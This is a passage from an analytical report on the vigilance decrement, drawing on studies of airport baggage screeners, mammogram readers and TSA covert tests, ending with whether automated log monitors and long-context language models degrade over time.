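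Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. On average, a screener had to see 125 fictional threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, and 481 for a reliability of 0.9, which is desirable when a score can lead to retraining. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

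The scores also became less informative over time. As the average hit rate rose to around 90 percent, screeners differed less, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learnt to recognise the fictional threats. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, showing each object from four angles, so an average screener saw each object more than once a year, although in a different bag each time.

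Riz à Porta and others found that screeners considered about a third of fictional threats unrealistic. Screeners who detected more fictional threats tended to do better in covert tests with real objects, but hit rates were lower in those tests, so a screener who detects 90 percent of fictional threats probably detects less than 90 percent of real ones.

The most serious limitation of these systems for studying the vigilance decrement is that they usually can't measure false alarms. They count the real bags a screener rejects, but many of those bags do contain a forbidden liquid or a laptop the passenger should have taken out. Without a false-alarm rate, researchers can't tell whether screeners miss more threats because their sensitivity has dropped or because they have adopted a stricter criterion.

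Each screener also sees too few fictional threats for researchers to measure that person's decline. At 5.4 bags a minute, with a fictional threat in 2.9 percent of them, a 20-minute session contains about three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 94 to 92 percent, researchers would need about 5,100 fictional threats, half from early in sessions and half from late. At 345 per half-year, one screener would take more than seven years to see that many.

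### Detection during real shifts

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) tracked how well screeners at an airport detected fictional threats over periods of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, the hit rate stayed stable when screeners analysed images slowly. When they analysed more than the median of 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. The miss rate more than doubled, from 6 to 13 percent, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the EU requires screeners to stop.

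In the four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let some screeners continue past that point. They randomly divided staff at one checkpoint of an international airport into two groups and analysed data from the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 in the study group could screen for up to an hour but stop whenever they felt tired or lost concentration. The 19 in the control group kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the passengers, and together they inspected 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

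The two groups performed almost identically overall:

| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Fictional threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags rejected | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Within the longer sessions, screeners rejected fewer bags and decided faster as time went on. Their hit rate fell clearly only when the task load, the number of images they analysed per minute, was high. In the researchers' model, the hit rate at high load falls from about 87 to 81 percent between an early point in the session and a late one (one standard deviation before and after the average time). At average load it falls from 87 to 85 percent, and at low load it rises by about one percentage point.

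The fall in detection at average load was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that detection stayed constant. The data are consistent with anything from almost no change to a fall of about 3.5 percentage points, which would raise the miss rate by more than a quarter.

Screeners also partly control their own load. A screener who hurries analyses more images per minute, so her load would count as high in the study even if passengers were arriving at the usual rate. Hurrying could then cause both the high load and the extra misses. The researchers didn't assign load at random, and busy periods may also bring different kinds of luggage.

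The two studies also differ on how much load is too much. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' longer sessions averaged roughly seven images a minute and showed no clear decline, though Meuter and Lacherez would have counted that rate as high. The screeners spent 3.6 seconds on each image, so they were examining bags for less than half of each minute. The threshold may depend on how much time screeners have between bags, or on the equipment and the airport.

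A much larger study found a decline even within ordinary sessions. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 fictional threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years, in sessions of up to 25 minutes. The hit rate fell over the session, and fell faster at high load, but the decline was tiny. Their model implies a fall from about 87.2 to 86.6 percent between an early and a late point, again one standard deviation either side of the average. Their large sample let them detect a change too small to detect in the field study.

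Screeners in that study had a hit rate 1.14 percentage points higher in a remote room than beside the noisy passenger lanes. Their hit rates declined equally in both places, so noise and impatient passengers can't be the main cause of the decline.

As the session went on, screeners also took less time to pass bags in which they missed a threat, but hardly any less time to report the threats they found. This suggests that they stopped searching sooner. A simple loss of mental resources does not easily explain this, because it should make people slower. Both research teams prefer Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people search less thoroughly to conserve their resources before they run out. But neither team measured resources, so screeners could equally have decided that a longer search was not worth the effort.

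### Whether the data support 20 minutes

The field evidence gives some support for limiting long sessions at busy times, but little for stopping everyone after exactly 20 minutes. Meuter and Lacherez found that busy screeners got markedly worse between 20 and 30 minutes. But in the longer field study, Buser and colleagues classed the load as high for only 15 percent of images, so preventing high load would have raised the overall hit rate only slightly.

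Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider session limits of 30 or 40 minutes if studies at other airports give similar results. The screeners who answered their survey said screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and the ideal session lasted about 32. CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for security research that Schwaninger chairs, also considers 30 to 40 minutes feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades.

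The sessions that reached 50 minutes were not a random sample. Screeners chose to end 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions, and outside events cut others short. If people stop when they notice their attention failing, the remaining data come from people who still feel able to continue. The stable hit rate is therefore good evidence for letting screeners choose when to stop within an hour, but much weaker evidence for making them work the full hour.

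Differences between people were larger than the effect of time. Hit rates in the study group had a standard deviation of seven points, so a fairly good screener and a fairly poor one differed by about 14 points, more than twice the decline at high load. An airport might gain more from selecting and training screeners than from shortening sessions, but it can do both, and shortening sessions is much easier.

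### Whether fictional threats keep detection up

Airports also hope fictional threats will make screeners better at finding real ones, and the low-prevalence effect gives a good reason to expect this. An ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would miss about 37 percent of threats if 3 percent of bags contained one, but nearly all of them if only one bag in a million did. The feedback might also help, since feedback reduced the decrement on Mackworth's clock.

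People also missed more threats in simulated surveillance when threats were rare. In an experiment described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people watching several camera feeds missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25 percent when threats were more frequent. Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport officers also did better after a set of X-rays with many banned items.

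These results show that people find more targets when targets are common, but adding fictional threats doesn't make real ones any more common. If a screener can recognise the fictional threats by their artificial look, she has no reason to become more willing to report real ones. She may even grow careless, assuming that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat.

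An airport could measure the benefit by varying the rate of fictional threats at random and comparing how many real objects screeners find in covert tests. The field studies of time on task could not measure it, because they all used fictional threats to measure detection. If the fictional threats do help people stay attentive, these studies underestimate how much detection would decline without them.

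### The CO-OPS trial

Researchers studied the decrement in a randomised trial at English breast screening centres. Two readers there examine every woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 40 women and in the same order. If both readers become less vigilant during a batch, they do so on the same women. If one reader reversed the order, the women near the end of one reader's batch would be near the start of the other's.

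Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this at 46 centres for a year. The trial, CO-OPS, included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers: 186 radiologists, 143 specially trained radiographers and 31 breast clinicians. Just before a reader opened a batch, a computer randomly chose whether its two readers would go through it in the same or opposite directions. In some same-direction batches both readers went backwards, so a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

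| | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference overall, or for younger women, the first and last five cases in a batch, or the first batch of the day. Readers did not follow the assigned order for 13 percent of women in the opposite-order group, which would have diluted any benefit slightly. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

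The researchers then tested, in an unplanned analysis, whether individual readers got worse during a batch. Using the first reader's decisions, they counted a cancer as detected only if that reader had recalled the woman and later tests confirmed it. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95 percent confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048).

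But readers recalled fewer women as the batch went on. The first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4 percent at the first position to 4.6 percent at the 40th. Most recalled women don't have cancer, so readers were making fewer false alarms, with no measurable drop in the number of cancers they detected.

### Fewer recalls without fewer cancers

The NIHR, the British health research body that funded the trial, summarised this as an improvement in readers' performance and concluded that there is no loss of vigilance up to about 40 readings. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the results also fit readers applying a stricter criterion with no change in sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity must have risen if readers detected exactly as many cancers with fewer false alarms.

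Suppose 1 percent of women have a cancer that a reader could find, and the reader detects 85 percent of these cancers at the start of a batch. A recall rate of 6.4 percent then implies a false-alarm rate of about 5.6 percent and a d′ of 2.6. If the reader becomes stricter and recalls only 4.6 percent of women, her false-alarm rate falls to 3.8 percent and her hit rate to 80 percent. She would then detect 8.0 cancers per thousand women instead of 8.5, a ratio of about 0.94. This ratio is just inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest vigilance decrement of this kind.

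Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Readers who already recall women on minimal signs of cancer can become stricter and miss very few additional cancers, because most of the women they stop recalling don't have cancer.

The results for mammograms and baggage are therefore closer than they first appear. Among busy screeners, hits fell from 94 to 92 percent after 20 minutes, a drop that would be well within the mammogram trial's interval. Their drop to 87 percent after 30 minutes would be just outside it.

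Some of the fall in recalls may have come from differences between the cases. Fewer than half the batches had a 40th case, so the late positions represent only the longer batches. When the researchers adjusted for women's ages and whether they had been screened before, the decline in the odds of recall shrank from 17 to 11 percent. Even the unadjusted model implies a smaller fall than the one from 6.4 to 4.6 percent, perhaps because recalls dropped fastest at the start and the model assumed a steady trend.

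It is unclear why readers became stricter. Probability matching could explain it if they started each batch expecting too many cancers, but these readers examine at least 5,000 cases a year and should know how rare cancer is. Perhaps looking at several mammograms from the same machine helps a reader judge what is normal that day. An earlier observational study also found that reading in batches, rather than one woman at a time, lowered recalls without changing cancer detection.

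Expertise might have protected the readers from a larger decline. They have formal training, regular audits and an annual test. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced closed-circuit television operators were less prone to a decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes may also have kept the readers motivated. The trial had no novices and no low-stakes condition, so it couldn't test either explanation.

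Self-pacing is at least as plausible an explanation. Readers can linger on a difficult image or pause when their attention slips, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that control over the pace improves performance in vigilance tasks. But the researchers did not record breaks, and they measured position in the batch rather than minutes of continuous work. A batch of 40 usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for much of the usual decrement to appear. If some readers took a break halfway through, they reached their 40th case after a much shorter stretch of continuous work.

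The screening studies count against the claim that the decrement exists only in laboratories, because busy screeners missed more threats over time in their normal jobs. The evidence fits Hancock's argument about enforced monitoring better, since detection declined most when screeners worked fastest and did not measurably decline among mammogram readers who controlled their own pace. But the two groups also differ in training, equipment and what they look for. A fairer test would randomly assign screeners to sessions of a fixed length or sessions they could end themselves, with the same flow of bags.

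### When a second reader helps

A second reader is useful only if she finds some of the signals that the first one misses. Suppose each reader misses 30 percent of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss the same cancer 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5 percent of cancers, so the second reader finds only half as many extra cancers as she would if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 1, she finds no extra cancers because they both miss the same ones.

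Mammogram readers who never communicate can still have highly correlated misses, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. If a quarter of cancers are so faint that each reader misses 86 percent of them, and each reader misses 11 percent of the rest, the correlation between two readers' misses is about 0.5. A third reader with the same strengths would also miss most of the faint cancers, so adding a person or machine with different strengths could help more.

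Time on task can also make two readers miss the same cancers, which CO-OPS was designed to prevent, but the effect is small even when the decrement is large. Suppose each reader misses 20 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch and 40 percent in the second, and their misses are otherwise independent. If they read the batch in the same order, they both miss 4 percent of the cancers in the first half and 16 percent in the second, or 10 percent on average. If they read it in opposite orders, they both miss 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4) throughout.

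If 1 percent of women have a detectable cancer, reversing the order would find one more cancer per 5,000 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had designed the trial to detect one more per 2,000, based on routine records from eight centres. On these assumptions, the miss rate would have to rise from about 14 percent in the first half of a batch to 46 percent in the second to produce a gain that large.

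The randomised comparison could therefore have failed to detect a severe decrement. The unplanned analysis of individual readers is better evidence of whether one occurred, despite its weaknesses. If misses had risen from 20 to 40 percent, each reader's detections would have fallen by a quarter. The confidence interval from that analysis rules out a fall of much more than 7 percent between the first case and the 40th.

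## What covert airport tests measure

In a covert test, undercover staff try to bring a prohibited item, such as a gun or a fake bomb, through a working checkpoint. Officers have to find a physical object on a person or in a bag, whereas the field studies of screeners used fictional images. In the two best-known rounds of American tests, officers reportedly failed about 80 percent of the time or more. These results can't show whether screeners became less vigilant over time, because the published figures don't include how long anyone had been on duty.

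### The results that became public

The best-known figure comes from a leak to ABC News. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US airport screening, had failed 67 of 70 tests. Their sources were officials briefed on a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which audits the TSA. According to The Washington Times (2015), the disclosure led to the removal of the TSA's acting head.

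The full results are classified. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), leaves out the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), Inspector General Roth told a Senate subcommittee that the results were "disappointing and troubling" but gave no failure rate.

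Roth's account also differs from the leak. ABC News described tests at dozens of airports by "Red Teams", specialists who pose as attackers, while Roth described tests at eight airports by auditors with no special knowledge or training.

The evidence for the second figure is even weaker. In *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons*, Bach (2017) cites a single ABC News source who put the failure rate in a later round of tests "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms that auditors found weaknesses in both officers' performance and equipment, but gives no failure rate.

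The 80 percent result may be an improvement on 2015, as Bach says, but the number of tests is not public, and the auditors may have used different items. If there were only 20 tests, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 58 to 92 percent, which overlaps the interval for 2015.

These two rounds are a small part of the testing. DHS OIG carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2015. In a 2014 test of checked baggage, auditors found no improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in between. HSToday describes another test of checked baggage, whose details were also withheld. The two leaked rates may not be typical of these tests, because officials and journalists have more reason to pass on a shocking result than a dull one.

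### What 67 failures in 70 tests can tell

Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests is a failure rate of 95.7 percent. If the tests were independent and each had the same chance of failure, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval would run from about 88 to 98.5 percent, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the result.

But the interval accounts only for chance in tests like these. It does not apply to screening of ordinary passengers, because the auditors did not choose items and hiding places at random from what passengers carry. Suppose officers miss 96 percent of carefully hidden test items but only 10 percent of ordinary prohibited items, such as a pocket knife forgotten in a bag. If one prohibited item in 100 is as well hidden as the test items, officers miss about 11 percent overall.

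The tests may not have been independent either. If auditors taped the same device to the same part of the body in ten tests, and the scanner could not detect it there, the ten failures would amount to little more than one finding. The number of different devices and hiding places is not public. Roth said the results were consistent at every airport, so the choice of airports probably mattered little.

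The results also depend on the testers' skill. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, called the agency's own Red Team "super terrorists" who knew its protocols and could hide things better than any real terrorist. That defence is weaker for the 2015 tests if the auditors had no special training, a point Zenko also stresses in *How Not to Red Team*. Still, staff of the office that audits checkpoints may know more about checkpoint weaknesses than most passengers do.

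The leaked figure also comes without a false-alarm rate, so it isn't enough to calculate d′ or c. With a hit rate of 4.3 percent, d′ would be about 1.4 if the false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent, but zero if the false-alarm rate were also 4.3 percent, meaning the checkpoint could not tell test items from harmless ones at all.

### From the scanner to the pat-down

A checkpoint passes a covert test only if officers recognise the item and keep it out of the secure area. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the usual test sequence in *Aviation Security* (2019). The table shows what must happen for a checkpoint to pass.

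| Step | Item on the body | Item in a carry-on bag |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The metal detector or body scanner responds to the item | The X-ray image shows the item |
| Interpretation | The scanner's software marks the place, and an officer acts on it | An officer sees something suspicious in the image |
| Search | An officer finds the item in a pat-down | An officer finds the item in the bag |
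| Reporting | An officer recognises the item as a threat and stops the passenger | An officer recognises the item as a threat and stops the passenger |

The officer reading X-rays has the job most like a radar operator's. At the body scanner, by contrast, software draws a box on a generic outline of a body wherever it detects something unusual. If the software draws no box for a hidden item, the checkpoint has missed it, but the officer had no signal to notice.

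A checkpoint can miss most hidden devices even if officers rarely overlook anything on a screen, because failures at several steps compound. Suppose the scanner marks 30 percent of hidden devices, officers act on 90 percent of those marks, and the resulting pat-downs find 15 percent of the devices. The checkpoint then stops 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.15, or about 4 percent of devices, roughly the rate in the leaked result. If officers acted on every mark, it would stop only 4.5 percent. Doubling the success rate of pat-downs instead would raise the share stopped from 4 to 8 percent.

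One of the 2015 tests shows this kind of failure. According to Fishel and colleagues, an undercover agent set off the alarm at a metal detector. Officers stopped him and patted him down, but missed a fake explosive taped to his back. They missed it while searching one man, whom the alarm had given them reason to suspect.

In a similar test at Newark in 2013, an investigator with a fake bomb on his body got through both a metal detector and a pat-down. Officers might search poorly because they have done pat-downs for hours, because nearly every alarm turns out to be harmless, or because nobody has taught them to search a person's back properly. The news reports don't give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

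### From failed tests to a decline over time

Anyone who treats a test in which screeners missed most covert items as evidence that vigilance declines has to assume that the screeners were at fault, that their mistakes were failures of attention, and that those failures became more common as the watch went on.

Roth attributed the 2015 failures to technology and procedures as well as human error, and said that auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". He also stressed that the tests covered the checkpoint as a whole rather than its separate parts, so an overall failure rate can't be split between machines and people.

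Not all the human errors were failures of attention, either. Zenko quotes Roth's testimony that human error was often "a simple failure to follow protocol". An officer might skip a step because her mind has wandered, because she has forgotten or never learnt the rule, or because she has decided that it isn't worth the delay.

The last assumption matters most for the vigilance decrement, and the published results contain no evidence for it. Officers who miss 96 percent of items throughout a shift get the same overall score as officers whose performance declines, missing 92 percent in the first half and 100 percent in the second.

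Even a full record of times would not establish whether officers in the 2015 tests missed more as a watch went on, because they passed only three tests. If half the tests came early in a watch and half came late, all three successes would be early about 12 percent of the time by chance alone. A test that almost everyone fails is a poor way to look for a decline, because it yields too few detections to compare.

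The size of the failure rate also suggests causes other than the vigilance decrement. In the field studies of baggage screeners, the largest fall in detection during a session was about seven percentage points. A fall of that size could not by itself make a checkpoint that catches most items miss 96 percent of them. But detection of well-hidden real objects might fall by more.

### Data that would separate the causes

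Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern of failures:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Officers miss more the longer they have been at one post, and fewer after a break |
| Rarity of threats (the low-prevalence effect) | Officers miss many items from the start, and fewer when test items become common |
| Equipment | The scanner gives no alarm, or experts cannot find the item in the saved X-ray image |
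| Procedure | Officers follow every rule and the item still gets through |
| Lack of knowledge or skill | The same officers miss the item in an announced, unhurried test |
| Time pressure | Officers miss more when passengers arrive faster, however long they have been at the post |
| Good concealment | The same officers find the same item when it is less well hidden |

The best way to test for a decrement would be to send testers through at random times, some just after an officer takes up a post and others just before she leaves it. Researchers would need nearly 800 tests, half early and half late, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 50 to 40 percent.

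The TSA may already have some of the data. Its Inspection office, which tests equipment and procedures as well as officers, can record when a tester enters the checkpoint, whether the X-ray officer stops the belt, and the brand of the machine. The TSA would have to match the entry time with a record of when each officer started at the post. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of a busy hour for the effect of a long watch. In fiscal year 2016, Inspection ran 280 tests of one scenario, explosive devices in carry-on bags, but GAO omits the results because they are classified.

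Some public evidence supports one of the rival causes, cluttered images. In early 2016, another TSA office analysed failed tests and found that X-ray officers had trouble judging certain kinds of object, given the time and mental effort the images required. The TSA then tried asking passengers to take organic materials and larger electronics out of their bags, to give officers a clearer picture. GAO reports that detection improved in the trial, which suggests that clutter had caused some of the misses. However, the trial also included more targeted bag searches, which could account for part of the gain.

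### The quality of the TSA's own tests

The TSA has run far more covert tests than the Inspector General, but many of the TSA's tests were poorly concealed from the officers being tested. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the agency hired a contractor in 2015 to repeat at 40 airports the kind of tests local TSA staff had been running. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates were probably too high.

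TSA officials suspected that officers had known about the local tests. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom officers would not recognise. Recognising a tester makes officers look better at detection, so the local tests were biased in the opposite direction from the Inspector General's, which used carefully hidden items that officers are more likely to miss than ordinary ones.

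If officers do better when they expect a test, at least some of the items they usually miss must be detectable with the existing equipment. But greater alertness may not be the only reason they do better, because an officer who recognises the tester knows whom to search, which is much easier than watching every passenger closely.

GAO also found that TSA headquarters sent airports recommendations based on the tests without requiring them to act or checking whether they had. The TSA responded by monitoring improvement plans for each airport, and GAO later closed its recommendation on this as implemented. The TSA also set up headquarters teams to repeat some of the local tests, as the contractor had done.

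GAO found in its 2019 report that the problem had persisted. It compared the two kinds of test over three six-month periods, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In every period, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local staff did, and the gap was larger than the TSA's standard allowed. Results for checked baggage met the standard.

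GAO's investigators found some likely reasons for the gap. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer told them that colleagues often recognised a test because local staff used the same bag every time. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some items were probably easier to find than others.

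The explanations recorded for failures were also unreliable. Testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to treat the procedure as important enough. None of these main categories was for lapses of attention, so a tester would have had to file a lapse under one of them. The headquarters testers GAO observed mostly chose the same category, and said they defaulted to it after ruling out the other two. Even if the TSA published counts of these categories, they would be poor evidence for or against a vigilance decrement.

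The TSA did not always fix weaknesses quickly after finding them. By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities to an agency-wide process for dealing with them. The TSA had closed only one, through a policy change two years after Inspection submitted it.

The TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations in 2019. According to GAO, the TSA's own review found that results from both local and headquarters teams were too unreliable for national analysis. The TSA had already stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, which collects results from a selection of airports to track detection rates for certain items over time and to understand why officers fail.

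## Whether a machine monitor declines during a watch

A machine monitor is an automatic system that reads a stream of data and flags signals in it, such as software that scans server logs for break-ins. It doesn't get bored or daydream, so replacing a human watcher with one seems like a way to avoid the vigilance decrement.

### The argument that machines do not tire

The argument has two premises. The first is that people detect less as a watch goes on because something in them changes, whether a mental resource, their control over attention or their expectations. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) treats a person's chance of a critical error as a function of time on task. The second is that a fixed model judging each item separately has no such changing state, because nobody retrains or adjusts it during the watch and its output depends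 only on the current item.

Such a model gives each item x a score f(x) and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold t. Neither f nor t depends on time. If the stream keeps the same mix of items, the score distributions for signals and non-signals stay the same, so d′ and the threshold are the same in the first hour and the hundredth. This conclusion needs only the second premise, while the first explains why people are different.

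A monitor whose performance stays constant can still be bad. A monitor with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.5 flags 50 percent of signals and 16 percent of non-signals in every hour it runs. The radar operator in the earlier examples had a detection rate that fell from 84 to 69 percent, with false alarms at or below 2.3 percent, so she was still far better than this machine at the end of her watch. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) describes a real case of this kind, in which language models without added knowledge of the logs caught most anomalies but often flagged normal events too.

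Some monitors fit the second premise well. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, a common method is to cut the log into sessions or windows and score each one. If nothing carries over between windows, the monitor can't get worse as it scores more of them.

But a monitor that judges each window separately also can't connect events in different windows. *ContraLog* (2026), which presents a trained log monitor, states that the system cannot detect an anomaly spread over more messages than its maximum input. Suppose an attacker tries one password an hour and each window covers ten minutes. No window contains more than one failed login, so the monitor misses the attack in the first hour and in every later one. To catch it, the monitor has to carry information forward, so the second premise no longer holds.

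### The clock error at Dhahran

Ordinary software can also accumulate errors as it runs. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran.

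After the Patriot's radar first picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next. It then processed only a region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system identified it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second since the last restart.

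The computer had to convert this whole number of tenths into seconds, and its registers held only 24 bits. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form. GAO's figures match a computer that cuts one-tenth off after 23 binary places, which makes each tenth slightly too short:

0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error reaches 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds. The gate is misplaced by the distance the missile travels in that time.

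| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift roughly 575 metres. The battery would have lost the missile at either speed. Israeli data had shown that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, at about 20 hours. If those percentages refer to the gate's width, the gate was about 275 metres wide, and the one at Dhahran, where the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, was about two and a half widths from where it should have been.

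The program was the same in the first hour as in the hundredth, but a number it used had changed, so a fixed program does not guarantee constant performance. A reboot would have restored performance, as a break did for Mackworth's watchers. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

People's detection rate usually falls most in the first half-hour and then levels off. The Patriot's clock error instead grew at a steady rate, and the system could still track targets until it had run for about 20 hours. After that, a battery would have lost every Scud flying at that speed, whereas a person whose performance has declined still reports most signals. GAO gives no figures for false alarms.

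The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. The Army received the Israeli data on February 11 and released corrected software on February 16, but the software did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the Patriot project office warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The system would still have worked at the end of an eight-hour test. Owners need to test a monitor for as long as they will run it in use to know whether its performance declines. The Army did carry out an endurance test afterwards.

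### How a language model's input grows

A bug like the Patriot's has a specific fix, but language models can carry a history forward by design, and people often use them for that reason.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Its trained weights stay fixed during use. If a monitor sends each log entry in a fresh request, the model judges each entry separately, and the argument for constancy applies. If the monitor instead keeps adding entries to one long input, entry 10,000 arrives with the 9,999 before it, so the model receives a different input than it did at the start, even if entry 10,000 is identical to entry 1.

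Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, writes that the human vigilance decrement has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". That is right about fatigue, but a model with a growing input is stateless only in a narrow sense, because the accumulated input affects each new prediction as a stored state would.

Earlier text affects later judgements through attention, the step in which a model weighs the tokens in its input against each other. Each token gets a score, and the model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence the model needs as

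a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of everything else.

A few earlier entries that closely resemble the evidence can reduce its share of attention more than thousands of irrelevant tokens. Suppose the evidence contributes 1,000 to the sum and each of 30,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.01. The evidence then gets 1,000 / 1,300, or 77 percent, of the attention. If one similar entry also contributes 1,000, that share falls to 43 percent. With three such entries, it falls to 23 percent.

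The first well-known evidence that models have trouble with long inputs came from the "lost in the middle" experiments in 2023. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), models answered best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. That pattern is no longer a reliable guide. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber put a relevant sentence at 11 different positions in inputs to 18 models from 2025 and earlier, and found an effect of length but no notable effect of position.

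### Whether length or competition does the damage

Hong and two colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must answer a question using one sentence hidden in a long text. They kept the sentence and the question the same and added more filler. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the question had less in common with the sentence. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that did not answer the question, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The three researchers work at Chroma, a company with a commercial interest in retrieval, but they published their code, so others can check the result.

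Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer inputs reduce a model's accuracy even when it retrieves everything it needs. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the problem and the question, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite both word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24 percent. On the simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, it lost well over half its accuracy within 7,000 tokens.

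They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems fell by one percentage point, and Claude 3.5's fell by 68. Accuracy still fell when they hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the evidence just as far from the question.

Liu disputes what this last experiment shows. Liu included a statement giving a secret code for a word, such as "river", and asked five small models for the code. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed between 96 and 100 percent accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler visible. When Liu hid the same filler from attention, as Du and colleagues had, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50 percent. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, so the loss may come from the gap instead of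 the length.

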